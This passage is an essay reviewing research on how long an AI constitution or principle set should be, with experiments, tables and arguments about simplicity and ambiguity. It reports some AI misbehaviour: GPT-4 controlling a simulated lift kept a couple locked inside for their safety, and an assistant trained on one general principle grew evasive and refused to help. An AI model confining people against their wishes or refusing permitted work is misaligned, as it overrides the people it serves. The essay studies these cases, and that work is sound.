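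*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) applies description length to a model's behaviour rather than its instructions, and favours behaviour in which each response is predictable from the others. This could be useful for training, but it leaves no written rule to inspect. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends the PAC-Bayes bounds to models that act as judges.

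The closest alternative for written instructions comes from Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*. They noticed that automatic methods for improving prompts tend to add one narrow rule after another, and they discourage the result using this measure:

number of tokens × (1 − average breadth of the rules)

Breadth is how much of the range of inputs a rule is relevant to. For example, *List each item one by one before counting* is broad, and *If the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables* is narrow. Since nobody can measure breadth exactly, a language model estimates whether each revision has made the rules narrower.

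They tested the method on logic puzzles and arithmetic. In one test, they optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and then tried them on puzzles with seven. Phi-3.5-Mini solved 50.5 per cent of the larger puzzles with a plain instruction to reason step by step, 46.4 per cent with a prompt optimised without the penalty, and 55.2 per cent with one optimised with it. So a penalty can help when the new cases are harder than those used to optimise the prompt, at least where every puzzle has a known answer.

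The exception in the secrets rule, *unless someone's life is in danger*, is familiar wording but applies to few conversations. A likelihood penalty penalises it only lightly, while the measure that Fu and colleagues propose would penalise it for being narrow. Their method does let a narrow instruction stay when the task needs it, so the exception could survive if the training cases included an overdose.

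## Experiments with shorter and longer lists of principles

Several groups have compared short lists of principles with longer ones. Most used preference data, in which someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They then tested how well each list of principles reproduced those choices, against a baseline of 50 per cent for random guessing.

### From preferences to a short list

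Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, reverses Constitutional AI, which uses principles to produce judgements. It starts from judgements and looks for principles in five steps.

1. A language model reads each pair, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. It does this twice per pair, once with a prompt that asks only for rules that pick out bad answers.
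2. A clustering program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to each pair. It votes for one of the answers or reports that the rule is not relevant.
5. The program compares the votes with the human choices. It drops rules that do more harm than good or seldom apply, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top *n*.

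A language model then reads the *n* principles and judges pairs with them.

The cap of *n* principles is a crude length penalty. It adds nothing for the first *n* principles and an infinite penalty for the next one, even if that one would correct many errors. Findeis and colleagues describe *n* as a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data. A smaller *n* reduces overfitting but leaves less room for principles that matter in only a few cases.

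The ranking that determines which principles fit under the cap favours broad ones. A rule that applies to 100 pairs and gets 60 right and 40 wrong scores 20, while a rule that applies to five life-and-death pairs and gets all five right scores 5.

To see how many principles a list should have, Findeis and colleagues created 30 pairs using three hidden rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The language model reproduced 52 per cent of the choices with one principle, 75 per cent with three, 87 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. Three perfect principles would have been enough, but a list of three has no room for a duplicate or a badly worded rule. A drafter who capped the list at the true number of rules would therefore have done worse than one who allowed a few more.

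This test has two weaknesses. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 14 points for lists of three or more principles. The researchers also used the same 30 pairs to write the principles and to score them, so the test could not detect overfitting. They chose *n* = 5 for their main experiments.

They then compared a language model given the principles with the same model asked only to pick the better answer. In the table, AlpacaEval is a benchmark for following instructions, Chatbot Arena is a website where the public compares chatbots, and PRISM is a collection of conversations, many on controversial topics, with 1,396 people of varied backgrounds. Only the AlpacaEval rows use pairs that the algorithm had not seen.

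| Choices to reproduce | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, green and lemon (invented) | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers (invented) | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, with every choice reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, with every choice reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 88.9% | 94.4% |
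| PRISM, people from one region | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, people from another region | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The principles helped most where people's choices conflicted with the model's own preferences. Where the model already shared the annotators' preferences, as on the ordinary AlpacaEval data, it did best with no principles, and five principles made it about four points worse. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the model focused on the compressed list and neglected its own more detailed understanding. They also instructed the model to choose at random when no principle applied, which probably hurt its performance too.

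The content of the principles mattered more than their number. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering and filled the list with random candidates, accuracy fell from 87 to 52 per cent on the cats, green and lemon pairs, and from 66 to 41 per cent on the reversed AlpacaEval pairs. When they left near-duplicates in the list, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose from 66 to 70 per cent. A length penalty would discourage repeated principles, but the researchers suggest that repetition may help a model overcome a strong leaning the other way. This is tentative, because the rise is small compared with the spread between runs.

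These experiments measure how well a list predicts annotators' preferences, not whether its principles are morally correct. The most accurate list for the ordinary AlpacaEval data began with a rule to select the response that "includes redundant information". In a larger check, a rule favouring overly long answers matched 57 per cent of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58 per cent on PRISM. A short list that predicts preferences well may therefore partly reflect the annotators' weaknesses, such as a presumably unintended preference for padding.

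### Beyond 20 or 30 principles

Clifford and colleagues examined what happens when a list of five principles grows. They paired each of six language models with AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, giving 18 combinations. For each, they added principles one at a time and decided each comparison by a majority vote of the principles.

Adding principles beyond the first 20 to 30 improved accuracy little, and on Chatbot Arena it lowered accuracy because the weaker additions outvoted better principles. With fewer than 20 principles, the results were noisy for some data sets and models. The researchers settled on 30.

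The decline is weak evidence against long principle sets in general, because it depends on how the principles are combined. In a majority vote each principle counts equally, so three mediocre principles can outvote two good ones. In a decision list, a rule added just before the default applies only to cases that no earlier rule has settled, so it can override only the default. The procedure also added the most useful principles first, which makes diminishing returns almost inevitable, but drafters who add a clause after each hard case do not work in that order.

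Clifford and colleagues used a vote because testing a language model's own judgement at every length would have needed far more computation. This leaves a gap in the evidence on whether short lists are easier to apply. Of these experiments, only the one by Findeis and colleagues, which tested one to ten principles, varied the length of a list that a model read as a whole. They note that the best length depends on how many principles the model can handle at once. Neither experiment tested whether a model still follows the two-hundredth clause of a long document.

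A two-part code would have stopped adding principles well before 30. Ten principles that Clifford and colleagues print from one run average nine words each, so 30 would have about 270 words. At two bits a word, which is probably too low, the list takes 540 bits. The first batch of principles reproduced 69.5 per cent of the training choices. For 800 comparisons, listing the errors then takes about 710 bits, compared with 800 bits for sending the choices directly. That saves only 90 bits, far fewer than the 540 needed for the list, so the code would reject the whole list. At the same accuracy, it would accept the list only with about 4,800 comparisons or more.

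The principles' combined vote still predicted 60.7 per cent of new comparisons correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Preferences are so noisy that even a useful list compresses them very little, so a drafter who strictly followed the description-length criterion would have lost a modest but real gain in held-out accuracy.

### Picking the list that fits best

Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing 30 principles from a larger pool. The first ranks each principle separately by its correct votes minus its incorrect votes and takes the top 30. The second adds one principle at a time, choosing the one that most improves the majority vote on the training comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting votes for the first batch of principles and for a batch that a language model had refined.

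| Principles | How the 30 were chosen | Training comparisons | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | Best combined vote | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| First batch | Best individual scores | 66.8% | 62.7% |
| Refined batch | Best combined vote | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| Refined batch | Best individual scores | 69.4% | 65.9% |

For the first batch, choosing by combined vote gained almost four points on the training data, but this improvement did not seem to carry over to new data. The score there fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margins of error of about two points. Clifford and colleagues say this method may be slightly overfitting.

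All four lists have 30 principles, so a penalty on the number of principles gives them the same score and cannot detect the overfitting, which comes from the search. The first batch had 100 candidates, and there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 of them, so specifying one choice takes 85 bits. A search over combinations can exploit those that fit the training data by chance, which ranking principles separately cannot do. The refined batch had only 50 candidates, so specifying a choice takes 45 bits. Its combined vote scored five points lower on new data than on training data, compared with nine points lower for the first batch. Better principles may also explain part of that difference.

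The researchers kept the combined vote anyway because it produces more varied lists, which give a reader more information for the same number of principles. The individual ranking tends to fill the list with near-copies. In one printed example, several of the top ten principles for the refined batch are slightly reworded requests for specific examples or details.

### Principles that say "unless"

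To refine their principles, Clifford and colleagues first tested each candidate on up to 100 training comparisons. They discarded those that seldom applied and, in most set-ups, those that were right less than 55 per cent of the time. They sent principles that were right between 55 and 65 per cent of the time back to a language model, along with examples of their failures and successes. They asked the model to specialise each one by adding conditions or exceptions that would correct the failures and keep the successes.

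None of the first ten principles printed for the original method has an exception. A typical one is to choose the response with "more specific hashtags". In the refined list, four of the first ten have an "unless" clause, and two more have an "except when" or an "only when". One of these principles is to choose answers with concrete details about features, "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The first ten principles total 90 words in the original list and 166 in the refined list.

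The longer principles predicted better, at least under a majority vote. These are averages over the six language models, on new comparisons.

| Data set | Majority vote, original | Majority vote, refined | Language model as judge, original | Language model as judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 61.3% | 67.2% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| PRISM | 63.5% | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
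| All | 60.7% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 65.5% |

(The 60.7 per cent belongs to the same vote that the previous table puts at 61.5. Clifford and colleagues describe the two sets of figures as matching, but they differ by about a point.)

The vote improved in 16 of the 18 combinations, and both exceptions used GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. A language model that judged with the whole list gained only one point, within the margin of error. A capable judge probably lets a request for brevity override a taste for detail without being told to, whereas a vote depends only on what is written.

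A penalty on exceptions would have led a drafter to choose the worse list. If conditions are as common in all 30 refined principles as in the ten printed ones, the refined list has about 18. The penalty of two points per exception that worked for the secrets rule would then take 36 points off its score. A much smaller penalty would also fail, because the drafter subtracts it from accuracy on the sample, where the refined list led by only 0.7 points (70.2 against 69.5). At a twentieth of a point per exception, the refined list would lose 0.9 points and the original list would win, even though the original is about four points worse on new comparisons.

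The exceptions seem to help by making broad rules usable. A rule that prefers specific details covers many comparisons and gets some of them wrong, so it needs an exception, while a rule about hashtags applies too rarely to need one. On AlpacaEval with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median principle in the original list applied to 4 per cent of the training comparisons, compared with 64 per cent in the refined list. Penalising exceptions may therefore produce narrow rules instead of simple ones.

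The refined batch went through both rewriting and a stricter filter, and either could account for the gain. Clifford and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing 12 rewritten and 12 unrewritten principles that had all passed the filter, then taking a vote with ten from each group. The rewritten principles did significantly better. But the rewriting also cleared up vague wording, and nobody ran the direct test of deleting the "unless" clauses and repeating the vote.

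Some clauses also have no effect. One principle gives preference to accurate instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus, then prioritize accuracy". Deleting that clause would save 13 words with no loss of accuracy.

The method also treats exceptions differently from the hurried drafters who wrote the clause about the tennis club. It gave the language model cases where the old rule worked as well as cases where it failed, and the new version had to pass the same test on up to 100 comparisons. The results support exceptions that have passed that kind of check, but not writing a clause for each complaint.

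The experiments also don't show how exceptions behave in moral rules. The exceptions in these lists concern brevity, formatting and the right amount of detail, where a wrong answer means that someone gets a reply they like slightly less. PRISM comes closer to moral disagreement, but it also records which answers people preferred, and people can prefer an answer because it flatters them. An average over hundreds of equally weighted comparisons also gives little information about rare, grave cases such as the overdose.

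### Pruning a constitution from 58 principles to 15

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened a list of 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution by looking for those that added little to the rest. They then trained models on both the full and shortened lists.

Their method needs no human verdicts. For each of 300 conversations from a data set about harmful requests, a language model picks one of two answers according to each principle in turn. If two principles nearly always lead to the same answer, they are strongly correlated. The researchers drew a graph with a point for each principle and thicker lines between more strongly correlated principles. Psychologists use the same technique to find which questions in a personality test measure the same trait.

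The method then keeps a principle only if it does not nearly duplicate another principle, falls into the same cluster when the calculation is repeated on resampled conversations, and has reasonably strong links to other principles. Fifteen of the 58 principles remained.

The researchers trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with all 58 principles and another with 15, using 11,230 conversations. The scores run from 0 to 1.

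| Test | Untrained baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to trick it out of its safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Overcaution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list was clearly better on one safety test, slightly better on another and slightly worse on the third. Reasoning scores barely changed. Removing 43 principles therefore did no visible harm and may have helped.

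It is harder to say why the two models differed. Kyrychenko and colleagues report one model of each kind, without margins of error, so part of the ten-point difference on the first test could be luck. They also report no model trained on 15 randomly chosen principles, so we can't tell whether using the graph to choose principles helped or whether almost any 15 would have worked as well.

A second test measured how well the models followed the individual principles. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with the baseline's, one principle at a time. Averaged over all 58 principles, it preferred the trained model's answers 45.5 per cent of the time when the model was trained on the long list and 45.9 per cent when it was trained on the short one. The short list did no worse than the long one, but both figures are under half, so training made the answers worse on average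 when judged by the constitution's own principles. The trained models did well on cautions such as avoiding aggression and badly on abstract ideals such as equal rights for everyone.

Pruning of this kind is more selective than a length penalty because it removes principles for repeating others, not for being long. It could still remove the exception for danger to life. The language model has to pick an answer for every conversation, even when the principle doesn't apply. For a principle about mortal danger, most of those picks would be nearly arbitrary, so its links to other principles would be weak and it would probably fail the third check.

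A larger test in the same paper by Kyrychenko and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It compared 185 principles with human preferences in 1,800 conversations. A principle against giving financial advice matched people's preferences 51 per cent of the time, about as expected for a rule that seldom applies. *Choose the response that provides the better answer* was one of the best principles on the conversations about helpfulness, at 68.5 per cent. It gives no guidance on what makes an answer better, and it did well because the language model could already judge fairly well which answers people consider better.

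### One principle for everything

If a principle without content can work well, a single sentence might be enough for a whole constitution. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), by Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model could learn good conduct from roughly one instruction, "do what's best for humanity".

The researchers wrote nine versions of one idea, about 160 words in all, and drew one at random for each judgement. Some asked which answer a person who loves humanity would prefer. Others asked which answer showed an AI putting humanity's good before its own interests, which is already a rather specific criterion.

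"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compares general principles with 20 specific ones, four against each of five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a willingness to take risks, and insistence on having its own identity. Both sets were used in standard constitutional AI training, in which a judging model uses the principles to choose between answers and a preference model learns to score answers from those choices. In the cleanest comparison, the questions and answers were identical and only the principles differed.

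The researchers then gave the preference models nine sets of questions, most with about 1,000 items, that paired a harmless answer with a risky one. The model trained on specific principles did a little better on average, though the model trained on the general principle came close on several sets. The general-principle model did worst on the desire for an identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone drafting a single general principle, which gives firm guidance only on traits that are obviously linked to the general goal.

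The general principle worked with a 175-billion-parameter model, the largest in the study, but much less well with a 52-billion-parameter one. The specific principles showed a similar improvement between these sizes, so the difference was not limited to the short constitution.

The result for ordinary harmfulness was more surprising. The researchers tested preference models on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. A preference model trained on the general principle, with a wider range of questions, did better than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness.

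Finally, they trained complete assistants. Crowdworkers rated the one trained on the general principle and human judgements of helpfulness nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the original constitutional AI method. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. But its preference model had learned from questions about such traits, while the other assistant's had learned from ordinary requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Its results may therefore be partly due to the questions rather than the principle.

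Without the helpfulness data, training on the single principle produced an evasive assistant that increasingly declined to help people after about 250 steps. When asked whether it had a right to its own identity, one version recommended consulting experts in ethics, philosophy and the social sciences.

Kundu and colleagues concluded that general and specific principles both have value, and that detailed constitutions give finer control over particular kinds of harm. They also noted that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, a drawback that no accuracy score would measure.

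Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since adopted a one-line constitution. Anthropic's constitution gives few firm rules and many reasons, which reflects some confidence in general guidance, but it is 84 pages long. OpenAI decided against a short list of goals for its Model Spec.

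## Why length depends on the language and the reader

The length of a principle set depends on the language its drafters use, and the conduct it leads to depends on who reads it. This applies even to a one-line constitution like the one Kundu and colleagues tested, which seems as simple as a principle set can be.

### Two vocabularies, two shortest rules

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The word "grue" applies to things examined before the year 2100 if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the same evidence, but they disagree about an emerald first examined in 2101. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but that is true only for someone who starts with the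 words "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2100 if they are blue and to all other things if they are green, would have to mention a date to define "green".

Moral vocabularies can differ in the same way. Suppose the town where people think a wife should have no secrets from her husband has two words of its own. To *shield* a secret is to keep quiet about it, unless a wife confided it and her husband asks, in which case one tells him. To *expose* a secret is to tell it, except in that same situation, when one keeps quiet. The table uses the invented code, with ten bits for a situation and five for an instruction. The town's list of instructions differs from the drafters' only in that "shield" and "expose" replace "keep quiet" and "tell".

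| Conduct | Drafters' vocabulary | Town's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone's secrets | *Keep quiet*: 15 bits | *Shield, unless a wife confided it and her husband asks; then expose*: 40 bits |
| Keep everyone's secrets except a wife's from her husband | *Keep quiet, unless a wife confided it and her husband asks; then tell*: 40 bits | *Shield*: 15 bits |

Both codes were fixed before anyone saw a verdict, so both meet the conditions for a two-part code. At set A's error rate, it takes about nine verdicts on such cases to outweigh a 25-bit difference. A drafter with fewer verdicts than that gets whichever rule is shorter in her vocabulary.

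### The invariance theorem

Information theory has a partial answer to this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some measures of simplicity are asymptotically independent of the language, which means that the choice matters less and less as descriptions get longer. The best-known result of this kind concerns Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The complexity of a text x in a programming language U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in U that prints x. By the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

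|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, which here is a program written in U that can run any program written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Because c doesn't depend on x, it hardly matters for a text of a billion bits.

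Principle sets are much shorter than that. Suppose the interpreter takes ten kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. Set B takes 260 bits, and Claude's constitution would take about 70,000 at two bits per token. The theorem then allows a change of language to reverse the order of any two principle sets of realistic length. The constant also has no upper limit. If drafters give the constitution a one-bit codeword, the new language is still general-purpose, and its constant is roughly the length of the constitution.

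With enough verdicts, the errors still outweigh the constant added by a change of language. Under the two-part code, set B overtakes set A after about 700 cases. If a new language added 80,000 bits to set B and nothing to set A, B would overtake A only after about 280,000 cases. Few drafters will have that many human verdicts on hard cases.

### A six-word rule with 32,768 endings

Which rule is shorter can also change between ordinary ways of writing rules, without invented words like the town's. *Follow the majority of the principles* and *Follow the first principle that applies* each have six words. Suppose there are 31 principles, each of which votes for answer A or answer B. Clifford and colleagues compare how many leaves, the end points where a decision tree gives its answer, a tree needs for each rule.

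The second rule is easy to draw as a tree. The tree tests whether the first principle applies, gives that principle's answer if it does, and otherwise moves on to the next principle. Each principle adds two leaves, one for A and one for B, and a last leaf covers cases where no principle applies, for 63 leaves in total.

Clifford and colleagues prove that any tree for the majority rule over an odd number d of principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves. With 31 principles, that is 2^15, or 32,768. They get this bound by counting how many combinations of votes a single leaf can cover.

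1. Take any leaf where the tree answers A, and suppose that the path to it has found fewer than 16 votes for A. The principles that the tree has not yet asked about could all vote for B, which would give B the majority and make the answer wrong. So every such leaf needs at least 16 votes for A on its path.
2. That leaves at most 15 principles unasked, and 15 votes can fall in 2^15 ways. No leaf for A covers more than 32,768 combinations.
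3. There are 2^31 combinations altogether, and A has the majority in half of them, which is 2^30. Covering 2^30 combinations with leaves that hold at most 2^15 each takes at least 2^15 leaves.

The bound is generous to the tree. One that stops as soon as either answer has 16 votes has about 601 million leaves.

So the two rules look equally complicated under a penalty on words, but the majority rule looks hundreds of times more complicated under a penalty on leaves. This affects which rule a learner finds. Clifford and colleagues trained small decision trees on the votes of their AI principles. With the refined principles, the trees agreed with a strict priority order on 95.5 per cent of new comparisons and with the majority vote on 83.7 per cent. The trees matched people's preferences slightly less often than the majority vote did (62.3 against 64.6 per cent), although that difference is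 within the margins of error. The researchers suggest that limiting a tree's size steers it towards rules that resemble a priority order, even where counting votes would fit the data better.

### "Do what is right"

The principle set *Do what is right* is only four words long in English. Following it never produces a wrong answer, because any wrong answer would violate it. But it doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what is right.

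The two-part code shows how much the total length depends on the executor. Suppose that the drafters have 400 verdicts and that their list of instructions includes "do what is right", so that the rule takes 15 bits. If the executor disagrees with the panel in 4 per cent of cases, the total is 15 bits for the rule plus 97 for the exceptions, or 112 bits. That is far below the 272 bits for set A and the 357 for set B. If the executor has no idea what is right and tosses a coin, the total is about 415 bits, which is worse than sending the 400 verdicts directly. The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference of about 300 bits comes entirely from the executor.

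Kundu and colleagues used the principle "Do what's best for humanity", which is only a little more specific than "Do what is right". It worked much better with their largest model than with a smaller one. A person from the town who read "Do what is right" would tell husbands what their wives had confided, and would sincerely believe that the principle supported this.

### Words that leave the work to the reader

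Few drafters would settle for *Do what is right*, but many use words that also leave some of the judgment to the reader. Philosophers call words such as "harm" and "fair" thick because they describe something and judge it at the same time. A reader told to *split the estate fairly* must still decide whether a daughter who nursed her mother for ten years should get more than her brother.

Like "reasonable", the word "harm" shortens the secrets rule when it replaces the two good exceptions. *Keep secrets unless silence would cause harm* takes 30 bits instead of 45. The executor then has to decide how likely the harm must be, whether losing money counts, which matters for the tennis club's treasurer, and whether a brother's annoyance counts, which matters for the pregnancy that everyone already knows about. Each of these decisions would take a clause to write down, so the penalty shortens the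 text by leaving them to the executor.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model given the rule "minimize harm" may count only physical harm or may include emotional and reputational harm, and may switch between the two unpredictably. The paper also describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out under the same law, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

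An executor's choice is also easy to miss. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Newsom, who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts, the model gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but under other prompts it gave the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare several plausible definitions and justify choosing one. In an animal cruelty case, another judge, Joshua Deahl, asked a model whether a dog is harmed by being shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. Hardly anyone would dispute the answer, but a principle set that relies on "harm" also needs an executor for the disputed cases.

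The evidence that vague wording helps drafters agree on a text is weak. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, studied statements from four online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found no consistent tendency for more ambiguous statements to attract support from both opposing camps. In a British experiment on finding common ground, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" responses and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. These findings are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers.

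### How often readers agree

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the choice of executor affects the answers when the text stays the same. They gave the same list of 30 principles to a language model, which read the whole list and judged freely, and to a majority vote of the principles. The two executors chose the same answer in 73.4 per cent of new comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. After the researchers rewrote the principles, mostly by adding conditions and exceptions, agreement rose to 78.4 per cent. Both figures have margins of about four points, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase is what one would expect if the new clauses put into writing some of what the model had been supplying.

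Changing the model also makes a difference. Six models each applied the same 60 principles. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time for the original principles and 73.0 per cent for the rewritten ones. A single model applying the same principle twice agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like models' own inconsistency, and roughly eight points come from changing the reader. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, produced the lowest figures. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time on the original principles, as often as one model agrees with itself.

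However, rewriting lowered agreement about whether a principle was relevant at all from 82.8 to 80.9 per cent, largely because of GPT-5.4-nano. Conditions that help a strong executor may confuse a weak one.

Those principles were about chatbot answers that people liked. He and colleagues tested rules closer to ethics. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules of the form "your response must…" and had five models judge whether chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 per cent for the rule about recognising universal equality and the rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

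They then took the five rules that produced the most disagreement among 12 ways of reading a rule, such as reading it narrowly or by its purpose. A single model did all the reading, and a second model rewrote each rule to reduce the disagreement. The scores below are averages over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, and a score of 0 means that all 12 readings agree.

| Subject of the rule | Words before | Words after | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
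|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 14 | 15 | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and property | 15 | 17 | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | 16 | 21 | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 8 | 13 | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 8 | 11 | 0.337 | 0.016 |

All five rules got longer, by one to five words, so a strict length penalty would have rejected every revision. But word count explains little here. The rule on torture grew by one word, and disagreement about it fell by nine-tenths, because a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader might fail it under the old wording, but any reader would pass it under the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning. Still, readers agree more partly because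 the new rule requires less, since an assistant that stays silent while a user praises torture arguably breaks the old rule but not the new one.

### The same rule in a longer list

Language models also read a rule differently depending on the text around it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no major violations when it saw all the rules.

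Depending on the model, between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules got significantly different verdicts inside the full list, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Some of this leniency is probably right, because many of the largest changes affected style rules such as "be concise", which a sensible reader would relax on seeing a rule that asks for thoroughness. But the models also became more lenient about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy and trying to prevent imminent harm, which OpenAI places among its most important rules.

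The experiment helps answer whether short sets are easier to apply, which the experiments on lists of 30 principles left open. Liao and colleagues call a model inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the whole list conflicts with its verdicts on the separate rules. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Part of that rise is expected because more rules give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model overlooks a given violation in 2 per cent of conversations, and the oversights are independent, at least one occurs in 4 per cent of conversations with two rules and in 68 per cent with 57. The figures therefore show that long lists produce more conflicts, but not that a model reads each rule worse as the list grows.

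Inconsistent verdicts can also be reduced without shortening the list of rules. Liao and colleagues trained one model, Gemma-4-31B, to make its overall verdict match its separate ones, which cut its inconsistency from 71 to 38 per cent. The rules stayed the same, but the model's reasoning about each conversation grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200. In another test they kept the model fixed and let a program revise the rules. The two best revisions added rules that ranked the other rules by priority and exempted some from the ranking. One made 17.8 per cent of conversations consistent and the other 21.4 per cent, while about 4 per cent became inconsistent. A penalty per rule would count each added rule against the set.

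### Three ways to repair the measure

Measuring every principle set in a public language, such as ordinary English, stops drafters from inventing a term like "shield" to make a favourite rule short. A language model's probabilities are one way to do this. But a public language still reflects the people who speak it, and in some communities "shield" might already be an ordinary word with that meaning. Ordinary English also contains short words such as "harm", "fair" and "right", which readers can interpret differently.

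Banning abstract words wouldn't solve the problem of readers disagreeing about what a policy permits. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 alternative university policies on speech about violence and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 Americans, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged whether it permitted each case. The researchers then scored the policies using a dictionary of about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness. The scores bore little relation to how much the readers disagreed.

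A second reply is to count definitions towards the length. A drafter who wants to write "shield" must first define it in words that everyone accepts as basic. This restores the original order in the drafters' vocabulary, since the town's rule again has to mention wives and husbands. But definitions have to stop somewhere, and the people of the town would say that "keep quiet" is the term that needs defining. Counting definitions also works badly for thick words. To define "right" before using it, a drafter would have to write down the whole of morality, which is what the principle set was supposed to help with. A partial definition of "harm" is possible, but it may be worse than the word. In the hate speech experiment, the 30-word definition had a much larger penalty than *Is this hate speech?* and did no better on new comments.

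The most promising reply is to measure the text and its executor together. But adding up their bits would not help keep principle sets short, because the executor is so much larger than the text. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model that Kyrychenko and colleagues trained takes about 128 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, nearly two million times the estimate for Claude's constitution. If two principle sets share an executor, its bits cancel and the comparison depends only on the text, but the result holds only for that executor, so a company that replaces its model has to measure again.

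It is more useful to measure what readers do with a text. Dong and colleagues ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and average the two answers, so a reader who can't tell counts as half a yes. If x is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is

4x(1 − x)

A case's score is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. It is 0.36 when 27 of 30 readers think the policy permits the case and three think it prohibits it. A policy's score is the average over its cases. Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also tried simulating the readers with a language model. The simulated scores correlated at 0.48 with the human ones, which the researchers call moderate, and they tested this on only one subject. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

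He and colleagues show how such a score could be combined with a length penalty. They look for the principle set that minimises

disagreement in the worst case + λ × penalty

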